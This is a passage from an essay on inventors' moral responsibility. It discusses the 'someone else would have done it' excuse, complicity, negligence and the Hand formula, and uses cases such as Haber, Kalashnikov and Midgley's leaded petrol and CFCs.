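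The share also depends on the end date of the estimate. In the made-up example, delaying the whole curve by ten years removes 39 per cent of the benefit over 45 years, but 19 per cent over 100 years. The plant breeders' head start might well be a smaller share of the total in an estimate that ended in 2065, even if the amount in dollars was larger.

According to the population estimates, higher yields reduced births more than deaths, so a delay to the Green Revolution would have left the world with a larger and poorer population. On the total view of population, this reduction in population would count against the Green Revolution if the additional people would have had lives worth living. The estimates leave out environmental damage, the health benefits of better food, and effects that pass between countries through prices and trade.

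The ten-year delay is an estimate of what would have happened if none of the research centres had existed, so Norman Borlaug, the wheat scientist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 for his part in the Green Revolution, cannot claim credit for preventing all of it. Without him, the Rockefeller Foundation might still have paid for wheat research in Mexico, and the rice breeders in the Philippines could still have made their own crosses.

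## Does "someone else would have done it" excuse an inventor?

When a rival was close behind, an inventor can say that any harm the invention did would have happened anyway. Arms sellers make much the same argument. In October 2016, after allegations that British weapons sold to Saudi Arabia had been used in war crimes in Yemen, the House of Commons considered a motion to suspend sales. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) quotes Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replying that other Western countries "would happily supply arms" instead.

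Spelled out in full, the excuse is an argument with four steps:

1. If I had not done it, someone else would have.
2. The outcome would then have been just as bad, so my act made no difference.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse, so mine was permissible.
4. People deserve blame only for acting wrongly, so I do not deserve any.

The excuse "someone else would have done it" combines three claims: that the act made no difference, that it was permissible, and that the person who did it is not to blame. One can be true without the others. A lazy chemist might take a weapons job for the money and work so badly that he holds the project back. The world is then slightly better off than if a competent chemist had taken the job. He may still deserve blame, because he was willing to help build the weapon and slowed it down only by accident.

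### Would someone else really have done it?

The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research into an atomic bomb from 1935 because he feared that German scientists would build one first. He had good reason to worry, since two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (Forge, 2007) says that by the time the Americans had worked out how to make a bomb, it was clear that there was no German bomb to race against. Szilard then joined other scientists in urging the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored them.

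If Szilard could be wrong about this, so can people who stand to profit from a project, and they have a motive to believe that others would do it anyway. The strength of the excuse also depends on how likely someone else was to succeed, and how soon. If there was an 80 per cent chance that someone else would have made a poison that killed 1,000 people, making it added 200 expected deaths. Even a rival who was certain to succeed might have taken years longer.

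The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003). He defends a consequentialist view, so he accepts that an act is not wrong if it makes no difference. But he thinks few acts are like that. A scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons gives up the chance to do something more useful. Taking the job also makes such work a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. Refusing on principle might make other scientists slightly less willing to do such work, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

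Small effects of this kind can build on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. In a run on a currency, each person who stops buying it lowers confidence, which leads others to stop too. Similarly, a few people refusing to do weapons work could make it harder to staff.

Drawing on an argument by David Lyons, Glover thinks the obvious reply to the scientist, "What if everyone did the same?", helps less than it seems to. The scientist is proposing only that scientists should take chemical weapons jobs when somebody equally capable would otherwise take them. If everyone did that, the outcome would be no worse, so asking about everyone leads to the same conclusion as asking about the one scientist.

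People in large teams often use a weaker version of the excuse, which is that their own part was too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans each. Instead of taking a whole bowl, every bandit takes one bean from each bowl and points out that no villager would notice one missing bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many tiny contributions add up to a real harm, each counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. On this principle, an engineer who does 1 per cent of the work on a weapon is responsible for a fraction of the harm it does.

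Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough to make the act wrong. Taking the job could be the better choice for a scientist with no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work. Telling people so is also dangerous because, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, people who believed that harmful-looking acts are fine when they make no difference would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Glover accepts that in some cases the right view might be one to keep secret.

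### When the act really makes no difference

Suppose that on the same night Clara and Dev, who have never met, each pour enough poison into a village well to kill everyone who drinks from it. Twelve people die. Like Parfit's two gunmen, each can truthfully say that the victims would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would be to blame for the deaths.

The result is the same if the replacement never acts. Suppose Dev was hiding nearby and would have poisoned the well only if Clara had not. The excuse would clear Clara because Dev was ready to poison the well. Dev has poisoned nobody, so twelve people would be dead by poisoning without anyone having done wrong.

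The most natural conclusion is that an act can be wrong even when it makes the outcome no worse. Parfit's appeal to groups supports this when both people pour, since together they make the villagers worse off. A strict consequentialist might deny that Clara's act was wrong, but can still blame her for being willing to kill twelve people. She is blameworthy on either view, so the excuse fails even if the outcome would have been the same without her.

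Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide losses at the energy company Enron, rejected the excuse in his own case. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

### George the chemist

The best-known case against the excuse comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare (University of Notre Dame, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*). George opposes chemical warfare.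 The older man is not keen on it either, but points out that the work will go on without George. Whoever took the job instead would also pursue the research much more zealously.

A simple count of consequences favours taking the job, because George's family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks many people would doubt that this is the right answer. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. By that standard, George would be specially responsible for whatever he made in the job, however eager the other candidate was, but not for a deadlier gas that the other chemist developed after he refused.

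Williams connects this with integrity, which here means acting on one's deepest commitments. To take the job, George would have to set aside his convictions because of what a stranger would do. Utilitarians may call it self-indulgent to refuse just because the work would make him feel bad. Williams replies that George's revulsion expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to count among the consequences. Calling it squeamishness doesn't show that the belief is mistaken.

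Glover is not convinced by this attitude, which he compares to Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may even rule the world, but not with my help. He objects that refusing to take part in order to avoid personal guilt can be self-indulgent and harm other people. He also thinks we tend to confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think refusing was a mistake.

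Glover's objection is strongest when a refusal would lead to deaths. In Williams's second case, Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, the soldiers will shoot them all. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he denies that this is obvious. So special responsibility is a reason, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In George's case, the benefit is only a better income and somewhat slower research.

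Integrity is also a poor guide for people who have no objection to the work. Haber promoted chemical weapons with conviction, so running the gas programme did not betray his deepest commitments. Integrity therefore gives him no reason to refuse, although it gives George one. The idea that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves applies to both men.

### The conscientious insider

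MacAskill uses replaceability to defend some morally controversial careers, but his argument depends on what a person does with the job. In his example, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so she can give much of her salary to charity. If she had not taken the job, someone else would have. She will probably cause no more carbon emissions than that person would have, and perhaps fewer, because she cares about the climate. Her donations help people without anyone being made worse off.

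MacAskill does not extend this defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. In other jobs, a worker who harms the same people her replacement would have harmed must harm them no more than the replacement would have. If she harms different people, as a wheat speculator may hurt different poor families from those another trader would have hurt, the harm must be an unintended side effect. The good she does must also be much greater than the harm, unless she does less harm overall than her replacement. MacAskill grants that taking a job that violates one's real commitments may be wrong for the reason Williams gives. He also grants that highly paid colleagues may corrupt a person's values, and one remedy he suggests is a legally binding promise to donate.

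The argument that someone else would have done it only answers the objection that Sophie is adding to the harm. Her case is good because of her donations and restraint. The argument does little to excuse an inventor who keeps the money and does exactly what a rival would have done.

MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money they made to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Johnson made a similar point in his defence of arms sales when he added that the other countries would sell with fewer scruples.

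Insiders who claim to do the job more conscientiously than a replacement would have a better defence than "someone else would have done it", but the two are hard to combine, because the second assumes that it makes no difference who does the job. Insiders should therefore be able to point to something they did that a replacement would not have done, such as refusing a buyer or making a design safer. Schindler, for example, could point to the 1,200 people he saved. A government that defends its arms sales this way should be able to name the sales it turned down.

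Glover doubts that most people could take the weapons job and keep working just hard enough not to get fired. The scientist would have to deceive colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of the scientist's life. The scientist may also come to feel so much self-disgust that the plan fails.

People who design weapons also lose control of their work. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented the AK-47 rifle in 1946. In 2006, he told *The Times* that it distressed him to see peaceful people killed with it, and that he calmed himself by remembering he had invented it to protect his country. Forge thinks this is little consolation, because weapons research produces designs as well as weapons. People can keep making rifles from the same design after the original ones wear out, including for wars the designer would never have supported.

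Forge holds that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people unless the harm is justified. He does not think designers can satisfy this principle by choosing their projects carefully. A missile shield can protect an aggressor from retaliation, and a bomb accurate enough to spare a hospital can also be used to hit one. He advises scientists to do weapons research only when their country faces an immediate threat. Even then, he says, they should keep the patents and license them only until the threat has passed, an idea he admits may sound utopian.

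Kalashnikov could reply that without him the Soviet army would have adopted someone else's rifle. That is quite likely, and it means that his work added fewer deaths. But it does not satisfy Forge's principle, because another designer's willingness to supply the same means does not justify the harm. Kalashnikov also could not claim to be an insider like Schindler, who ran his factories from day to day, because Kalashnikov's scruples had little effect on who used the rifle once other people had the design.

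### Giving up the credit as well

If Haber is excused for the shells made with his process because a rival would have invented it anyway, it seems he also can't claim credit for the food it helped grow. MacAskill's charity worker lost most of her credit for the same reason, since someone else would have done her job.

If "someone else would have done it" reduces an inventor's blame for the harm, it must also reduce the credit for the good, though not necessarily by the same amount. If a rival would have developed Fritz Haber's ammonia process, but only after the First World War, then Haber made more difference to the supply of explosives in the war than to the supply of food over the long run. In that case, the excuse reduces his credit more than his blame.

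An estimate of how much difference Haber made should discount both the food and the shells for what would have happened without him, but a judgment of what he deserves should not automatically discount either. If a swimmer rescues a drowning child while another swimmer stands ready to dive in, the rescuer still deserves praise, even though the child would have lived anyway. An inventor who accepts praise for something a rival would have invented cannot then use the rival to escape blame. He could still argue that he intended the good and not the harm, but that is a different excuse, and its strength does not depend on whether he had a rival.

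### How people judge replaceable contributors

People tend to give less credit to contributors who were easy to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg tested this in three experiments with 100 participants each. In each experiment, half the participants read about a village where building a ship takes different craftspeople, such as a carpenter and a tailor. The villagers always succeeded, and these participants rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. The other half rated the gears in a working machine.

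The first experiment varied the number of possible replacements from none to three. Ratings fell as the number rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. In the second experiment, the replacements could be more or less busy. Helpers with four busy replacements got an average rating of 69.5, compared with 63.3 for helpers with four replacements who had time to spare. The ratings roughly followed the chance that at least one replacement would have been available. If there are n replacements and each has a probability p of being available, that chance is

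1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three replacements, the chance that at least one is available is 98 per cent if each is 75 per cent likely to be available, and 58 per cent if each is 25 per cent likely. In the third experiment, which also varied how busy the actual helper was, people who were easier to replace again received lower ratings.

The differences were fairly small, and some people ignored replacements altogether. In the first experiment, equal credit for everyone better described the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. The experiments are also mainly about causal responsibility. Participants rated gears in much the same way as people, although nobody thinks a gear deserves praise. Every outcome was good, so the experiments did not test Wu and Gerstenberg's expectation that replaceability also reduces blame for bad outcomes.

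As evidence about harm, they cite a 2013 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which people could take money and let a healthy mouse die. Of 124 people who decided alone, 57, or 46 per cent, took €10. In a market where one buyer and one seller bargained over how to split €20, 26 of the 36 sellers, or 72 per cent, accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76 per cent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. This is weak evidence that being replaceable makes people more willing to do harm, because nearly all of the increase appeared in the two-person market, where a seller could save the mouse by refusing and nobody else could step in.

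The market may not have been the cause either, because the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports a similar experiment in which taking the money meant that a leprosy patient lost a donation for surgery. When everyone had one round, 41 per cent of people outside the market and 42 per cent of those in it accepted 10 francs or less. Having ten rounds raised the shares to 69 and 75 per cent, and the gap between them was small enough to be due to chance.

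Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person could take €10, and if even one of them did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46 per cent of people who decided alone about one mouse. Those who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were more likely to take the money. In another version, people chose between €10 for themselves and a donation to children with cancer. Hardly anyone chose the donation after learning that an earlier member of the group had taken the money.

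All the mice died in every group. In any group where two or more members took the money, each of them could truthfully say, like Clara and Dev, that the mice would have died anyway. The rule itself made the deaths likely. If each person had a 46 per cent chance of taking the money, all eight members would refuse in fewer than one group in a hundred. But killing eight mice is worse than killing one, and Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 per cent of people would have killed eight for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. At that rate, nearly half of the groups would have saved their mice. Many people took the money because they expected someone else to, which helped make the excuse true.

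## When does an inventor answer for misuse by others?

Besides pointing to rivals, an inventor can point to the people who did the harm. Ruth sold a drum of concentrate, but her customer did the poisoning.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defence its best-known form in 1959. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes their rule that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation and not be acting in concert with the first. Lawyers say such an act breaks the chain of causation, though they still count the first act as a cause, since the man would have had no poison without Ruth's drum.

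Some limit of this kind is necessary. Honoré's 2001 survey, *Causation in the law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder. Nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the victim's death. Honoré adds that people need a similar limit on credit. Without it, a student's success in an exam would equally be the achievement of every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds experimental support for the idea that people pick out abnormal events and deliberate choices as causes.

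Inventors who deny blame because other people freely chose to misuse their inventions would also lose much of their credit for the good uses. Farmers freely chose to buy synthetic fertilizer, so if the gunners' choices reduce Haber's blame for the people their shells killed, the farmers' choices also reduce his credit for the harvest.

### Where the rule fails

Courts often hold people responsible for a harm even when someone else's later free act contributed to it. If a suspect uses someone as a human shield and a police officer shoots and kills the hostage, the suspect is still responsible for the death, though the officer may also be liable for negligence.

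One reason to hold someone responsible despite another person's later choice is that the choice was predictable. Gardner's *Causation in the Law* describes a British case in which a government department took young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. The department had to answer for the damage because vandalism is roughly what one would expect from unsupervised young offenders. Feinberg proposed replacing Hart and Honoré's principle with the general principle that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation.

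The rule also fails when the first person invites the harm. In a case from Blomberg, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar's choice to kill would be free, deliberate and informed, but Stringer would clearly share the blame. Intention can matter even when nobody could have predicted how the harm would come about. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that harm people can't foresee gives them no reason to hold back, but someone who is trying to cause harm already has good reason not to act.

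Most inventors neither want nor encourage misuse. Gardner suggests that we bear less of the risk when we give others an opportunity to do something than when we give them a reason to do it. That seems right, but we may still bear some responsibility if the opportunity was very easy to remove. Class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention someone who leaves a car unlocked in an area where theft is common. The thief is to blame for stealing it, but if the car belonged to a friend, the person who left it unlocked would owe the friend an apology and probably some money.

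Honoré reports a deeper criticism of the rule, that the best explanation of a harm need not identify who should answer for it. The poisoner's decision best explains the twelve deaths, but Ruth may still have to answer for supplying him. Blaming her does not make him less guilty. Gardner points out that a hired killer contributes just as much to a death as he would have if nobody had hired him.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

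People are most clearly responsible for what they intend. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* distinguishes the effects a person acts to bring about from side effects the person expects, and may even welcome, but does not act to bring about.

Inventors who do not intend harm can still be reckless or negligent. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003) takes its definitions of these terms from Feinberg. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without realising it when they should have. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to a neighbour's land. The farmer was reckless if he knew the fire might spread and did not care, and negligent if he never thought about how to control it. Some risks are reasonable, such as those created by speeding through a city to get an injured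 person to hospital.

Ruth was reckless if she suspected what the man wanted the drum for, and negligent if she was too pleased with the sale to wonder. If he had shown her the forged hospital papers, she would have been neither. Good intentions are not enough to avoid negligence. Feinberg also counts people as negligent if they weigh a risk conscientiously but have bad judgement.

Many scientists have claimed that these standards do not apply to their work. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that science needs complete freedom and that limits on its subject matter are unthinkable. Koepsell uses the term "firewall" for the resulting division of labour, in which scientists may investigate anything and only engineers and politicians answer for how people use the results.

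Douglas replies by asking when a job can release someone from an ordinary duty. Defence lawyers do not have to report their clients' past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has a comparable job in science. Knowledge is also not so valuable that it overrides everything else, since we do not let scientists test chemicals on children, no matter how much they would learn.

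Outsiders would also find it very hard to take over the duty. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, the physicist Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, and determined that it could not. Douglas asks who but the scientists on the project could have thought of the danger and ruled it out. To do this work, outsiders would have to follow a project at every stage and have the power to change it, which would end scientists' independence. Scientists must therefore either think about the consequences themselves or give up much of their freedom to people who will.

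This argument shows convincingly that scientists have the same duties as everyone else. The power of their work makes those duties more demanding in practice, much as a lorry driver has to be more careful than a cyclist. The argument does not establish how much risk is unreasonable.

Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* applies the same standard to dual-use research that makes viruses deadlier or easier to spread. Anyone who deliberately released such a virus would be the most to blame, but the scientists who created it might deserve some blame too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. Locking up the virus would not fully excuse them if they had published instructions for making it.

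### What double effect and complicity add

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional test for acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which permits such an act if it meets four conditions:

- the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
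- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
- there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

Selling dynamite to a mine can meet all four conditions, even if the seller knows that thieves may steal some of it. Ruth's sale of the drum fails the last condition, because the price of a drum is not a serious enough reason to risk a poisoning. Applying that condition requires much the same weighing as judging whether a risk is unreasonable, so the doctrine does not excuse recklessness.

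The doctrine of double effect adds the condition that the harm must not be a means to the good. A firm that could stay in business only by selling to poisoners would be relying on the harm for its profits, which is worse than failing to prevent it. The doctrine also doesn't help defend Haber's gas programme, because gas worked by injuring soldiers. Any defence would have to come from the ethics of killing in war.

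Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that another person commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility. On this account, a chemist whose process happens to be useful for making shells is at most complicit in the shelling, whereas Haber organised the attack at Ypres and was therefore a full participant in it.

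Complicity comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula, which in simplified notation is

Blame = (R × W × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew they were contributing to a wrong. W is how bad the wrong was. C is the size of the contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so is not to blame. An inventor who does not share the poisoner's purpose has an S of zero but can still be to blame through the first term.

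Nobody has real numbers to put into this formula, and its second term leaves out how bad the wrong was. Unless the measure of shared purpose already accounts for severity, wholeheartedly supporting a murder adds no more blame than wholeheartedly supporting a parking offence. The formula is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to calculate blame.

According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can be the best option in a bad situation, but that anyone who does so has "a case to answer". Their book begins with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. It is sensible to treat an inventor who sells a dual-use product the same way, as someone who owes an explanation that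 may turn out to be a good one.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz extends complicity to people whose contribution made no difference. Under his Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for what others do when he or she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this principle to the airmen who bombed Dresden. Each could say the firestorm would have been just as bad without him, but he would still have a moral connection to it that someone at home in Iowa did not. This is another reason to reject the excuse that a replacement would have done the same.

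Employees may say that they never joined in the harmful part of a project. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses Kutz's example of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it uses them in land mines as well as in consumer products. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company, whatever he thinks of its aims. In another example, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, where she helps develop a technology with likely military uses. Kutz thinks her claim to be only a laboratory researcher makes no psychological sense, given her work there.

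Pauer-Studer objects that some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they feel no tension. She would instead ask whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. Lawson (2013) would blame anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm.

Kutz's principle works well for people who take part in a harmful project, but it is much less useful for judging Ruth, who shared no project with the poisoner. Her blame depends mainly on what she could have foreseen and what she could have done about it.

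### How likely, how grave and how costly to prevent

Calling misuse foreseeable is vague, because almost anyone can imagine a harmful use for almost anything. To judge whether an inventor should have acted, we need to know how likely the misuse was given the information available at the time, how serious the harm would be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

An inventor does not have to foresee every detail of a misuse to answer for it. Honoré describes someone who wrongfully blocks a path and forces a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, we would naturally blame the passer-by, but Honoré asks whether falling and being pushed are really different risks. The answer depends on how broadly we describe the danger. It is enough that Ruth could have known that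 somebody might use her concentrate as a poison, even though she could not have known who or where.

A US judge, Learned Hand, combined probability, gravity and cost in a famous formula. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide who should pay for a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew had adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's own attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody on board noticed the leak or called for help. Hand held that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on whether

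B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. He ruled that the barge should have had an attendant on board during working hours. The harbour was so busy in wartime that the owner could have expected other people to be careless, so their carelessness did not excuse the owner's.

We can apply the formula to Ruth with invented figures. Suppose she sells 10,000 drums a year and one in 1,000 goes to a poisoner, who kills five people on average. This gives the 50 deaths a year in the original story. If we value a life at $4 million, L is $20 million and P is 0.001, so the expected loss is $20,000 per drum. Checking a buyer's identity costs $200 and stops half of the poisoners, which prevents an expected loss of $10,000. Ruth should therefore check her buyers. The check would be worth its cost if it stopped more than one poisoner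 in a hundred.

The powder saves 5,000 lives a year, or half a life per drum, which is worth $2 million. If no other product could do the same job, withdrawing it would cost a hundred times the $20,000 loss it would prevent. Under the formula, Ruth doesn't have to stop selling the powder, but she must be careful about who buys it.

P can also vary between customers. The man who bought Ruth's drum showed so many warning signs that the chance he was a poisoner might have been one in five. The expected loss from selling to him would then have been $4 million, while turning him away would have cost almost nothing.

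The formula leaves out several things that matter morally. It compares a burden on the seller or her customers with a loss to other people, but ignores that those people may have gained nothing and never agreed to the risk. It gives the same answer whether Ruth ignored the danger or failed to notice it, although ignoring it is usually worse. It also cannot settle what to do when nobody knows P, which is common with new technology. If the loss is large enough, tiny changes in a guessed probability can reverse the answer. Douglas notes that some legal theorists reject this kind of cost-benefit test and judge risks by people's rights and duties. Still, nearly every theory would require a precaution that imposes little burden when the harm is both likely and grave.

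### Leaded petrol and CFCs

The American engineer Thomas Midgley (1889–1944) played a major part in developing two products that did enormous harm, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The harm came from people using the products as intended, so it was not really misuse. Hart and Honoré's rule would not have protected Midgley, because drivers who did not know that the exhaust was dangerous were not making an informed choice to poison anyone. His case is useful for examining what an inventor could have known, because there is no malicious user to share the blame.

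In 1921, while working for General Motors, Midgley found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale in 1923. Midgley himself had to take time off that year to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, after workers at a New Jersey refinery died from exposure to the additive, he washed his hands in it and breathed its vapour in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

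These facts make Midgley much more blameworthy. He knew of the danger to workers, so his public reassurances were reckless at best. The danger to the public from exhaust was less certain. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, but it called for more research. Midgley was at least negligent towards the public, because he promoted the product before anyone had done that research. The harm could be grave and very widespread, and waiting for better tests would have done little harm in comparison. He also had an alternative, since he had studied alcohol as a way to prevent knock.

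Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs for refrigerators around 1930. The refrigerants then in use were often poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe in a kitchen but also allowed them to drift intact into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, thirty years after Midgley's death.

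Midgley helped damage the ozone layer, but he does not deserve blame for it. On the evidence available in 1930, the probability of this harm would have seemed close to zero, and he could not have designed a precaution against a process that nobody had thought of. He deserves some credit for making refrigerators safer. Of the two inventions, only leaded petrol is good evidence that he was careless.

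### Basic research and hindsight

This standard requires less of scientists when they cannot tell where a discovery will lead. A physicist who has no particular reason to expect misuse, for example, has little to guard against. This weakens the objection that the standard would stop basic research because its results are unpredictable. Douglas thinks the vast majority of research should continue, though scientists may have to change how they do some of it. Banning a line of research is very hard to justify, because we cannot know what it would discover and there are usually other ways to reduce the danger.

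Biologists gave an example of this in the 1970s. They worried about the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They paused some of the work, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards, and then resumed it. Douglas accepts that such care may slow science down, as careful driving makes a journey longer.

Delay can do great harm, as the estimates for the Green Revolution showed, so B has to include that harm. Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), also warns that too much precaution can leave research constrained by fear, and that using "dual use" as an accusation can make researchers keep quiet about risks. The objection is a good reason to keep precautions proportionate, but it does not justify exempting scientists from them.

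A harder objection is hindsight bias, the tendency for harm to look foreseeable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Most people who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who had learned that there was a flood thought the city was negligent. Kneer and Machery's finding that people infer carelessness from harm also supports this objection.

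The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the harm occurred, such as letters, test results and the precautions that others in the field were taking. Douglas thinks such evidence is easier to find for scientists than for most people, because they routinely discuss the implications of their work and publish much of what they say. This evidence distinguishes Midgley's two inventions. The harms of both seem obvious now, but only leaded petrol had critics who identified the danger at the time.

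Even old warnings need to be weighed carefully, because people warn about most new technologies and historians tend to look for the warnings that came true. A letter predicting disaster is weak evidence if its writer regularly predicted disasters. The warnings about lead were stronger evidence because they came from people with relevant expertise and were based on known effects of the metal.

### Duties after release

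An inventor who took every reasonable precaution before release may still have duties afterwards. Hand held that mooring a barge properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended. He found the barge's owner not at fault for the collision, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest from an attendant. But an attendant could have called for help and kept the barge from sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. Similarly, an inventor may be blameless for the first misuse of a product but still be to blame for doing nothing to limit later misuse.

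How much responsibility an inventor has after release depends on what they can still do. Ruth can change her sales procedure within a day, whereas a weapons designer may have no control over rifles that others make from the design. Williams-Jones argues that responsibility for research is shared because no single person or institution can oversee everything that happens to it. He would ask who can notice a risk and whether they have the means to act on it. His examples include AI systems that move from research into practical use, where oversight is fragmented.

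Inventors who expect to lose control of an invention should therefore take more care before releasing it. After the world eradicated smallpox in the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples of the virus. Some scientists opposed destroying them because they wanted the samples for more research. Koepsell reports evidence that the Soviet Union then turned smallpox into a weapon, and that samples apparently left at least one of the two official stores. Destroying the samples early would have removed this danger, but destroying the official stocks now would not eliminate any samples hidden elsewhere.

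Midgley's duties over leaded petrol lasted for the rest of his life, because he could have spoken publicly about its dangers at any time. He had no such duty over CFCs, since he died before anyone knew of the problem. The companies still making CFCs in 1974 had a duty to act because they could investigate the new evidence, look for substitutes and cut production. Any blame for unnecessary delay after that belongs to them.

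## Can credit for the good cancel blame for the harm?

Ruth earned blame for twelve poisonings through a few minutes of carelessness, but she earned little praise for a disinfectant that saved 100,000 lives, because she only wanted the bonus. Many philosophers think that, in general, carelessness is enough for blame but praise requires something more, such as effort, skill, sacrifice or a good motive. If they are right, an inventor can do far more good than harm and still deserve more blame than praise.

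### Why praise is harder to earn

Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023), in *Moral Bookkeeping*, call one version of this asymmetry between praise and blame the Mens Rea Asymmetry, after the legal term for a guilty mind. Under it, people deserve praise for a good outcome only if they intended it, but they can deserve blame for a bad outcome they did not intend. If praise requires doing the right thing for the right reasons, as Arpaly holds, a praiseworthy person must be aiming at the good. Blame requires only that a person disregard the reasons against an act, whether through malice, indifference or inattention.

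Douven and colleagues cite the philosopher Susan Wolf for the point about right reasons. Wolf's own asymmetry thesis, in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), is about freedom. She argued that people who could not have acted otherwise can still deserve praise but not blame, which makes praise easier to earn in one respect. In her view, a woman who cares so much about others that she could not walk past a drowning child deserves praise for the rescue, but a man whose upbringing left him unable to see anything wrong with cruelty does not deserve blame for being cruel.

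The two asymmetries are compatible because both depend on how people respond to moral reasons. The rescuer responds to them perfectly, while the cruel man has no chance to. Wolf's thesis does not excuse a careless inventor, who could have responded to them but did not.

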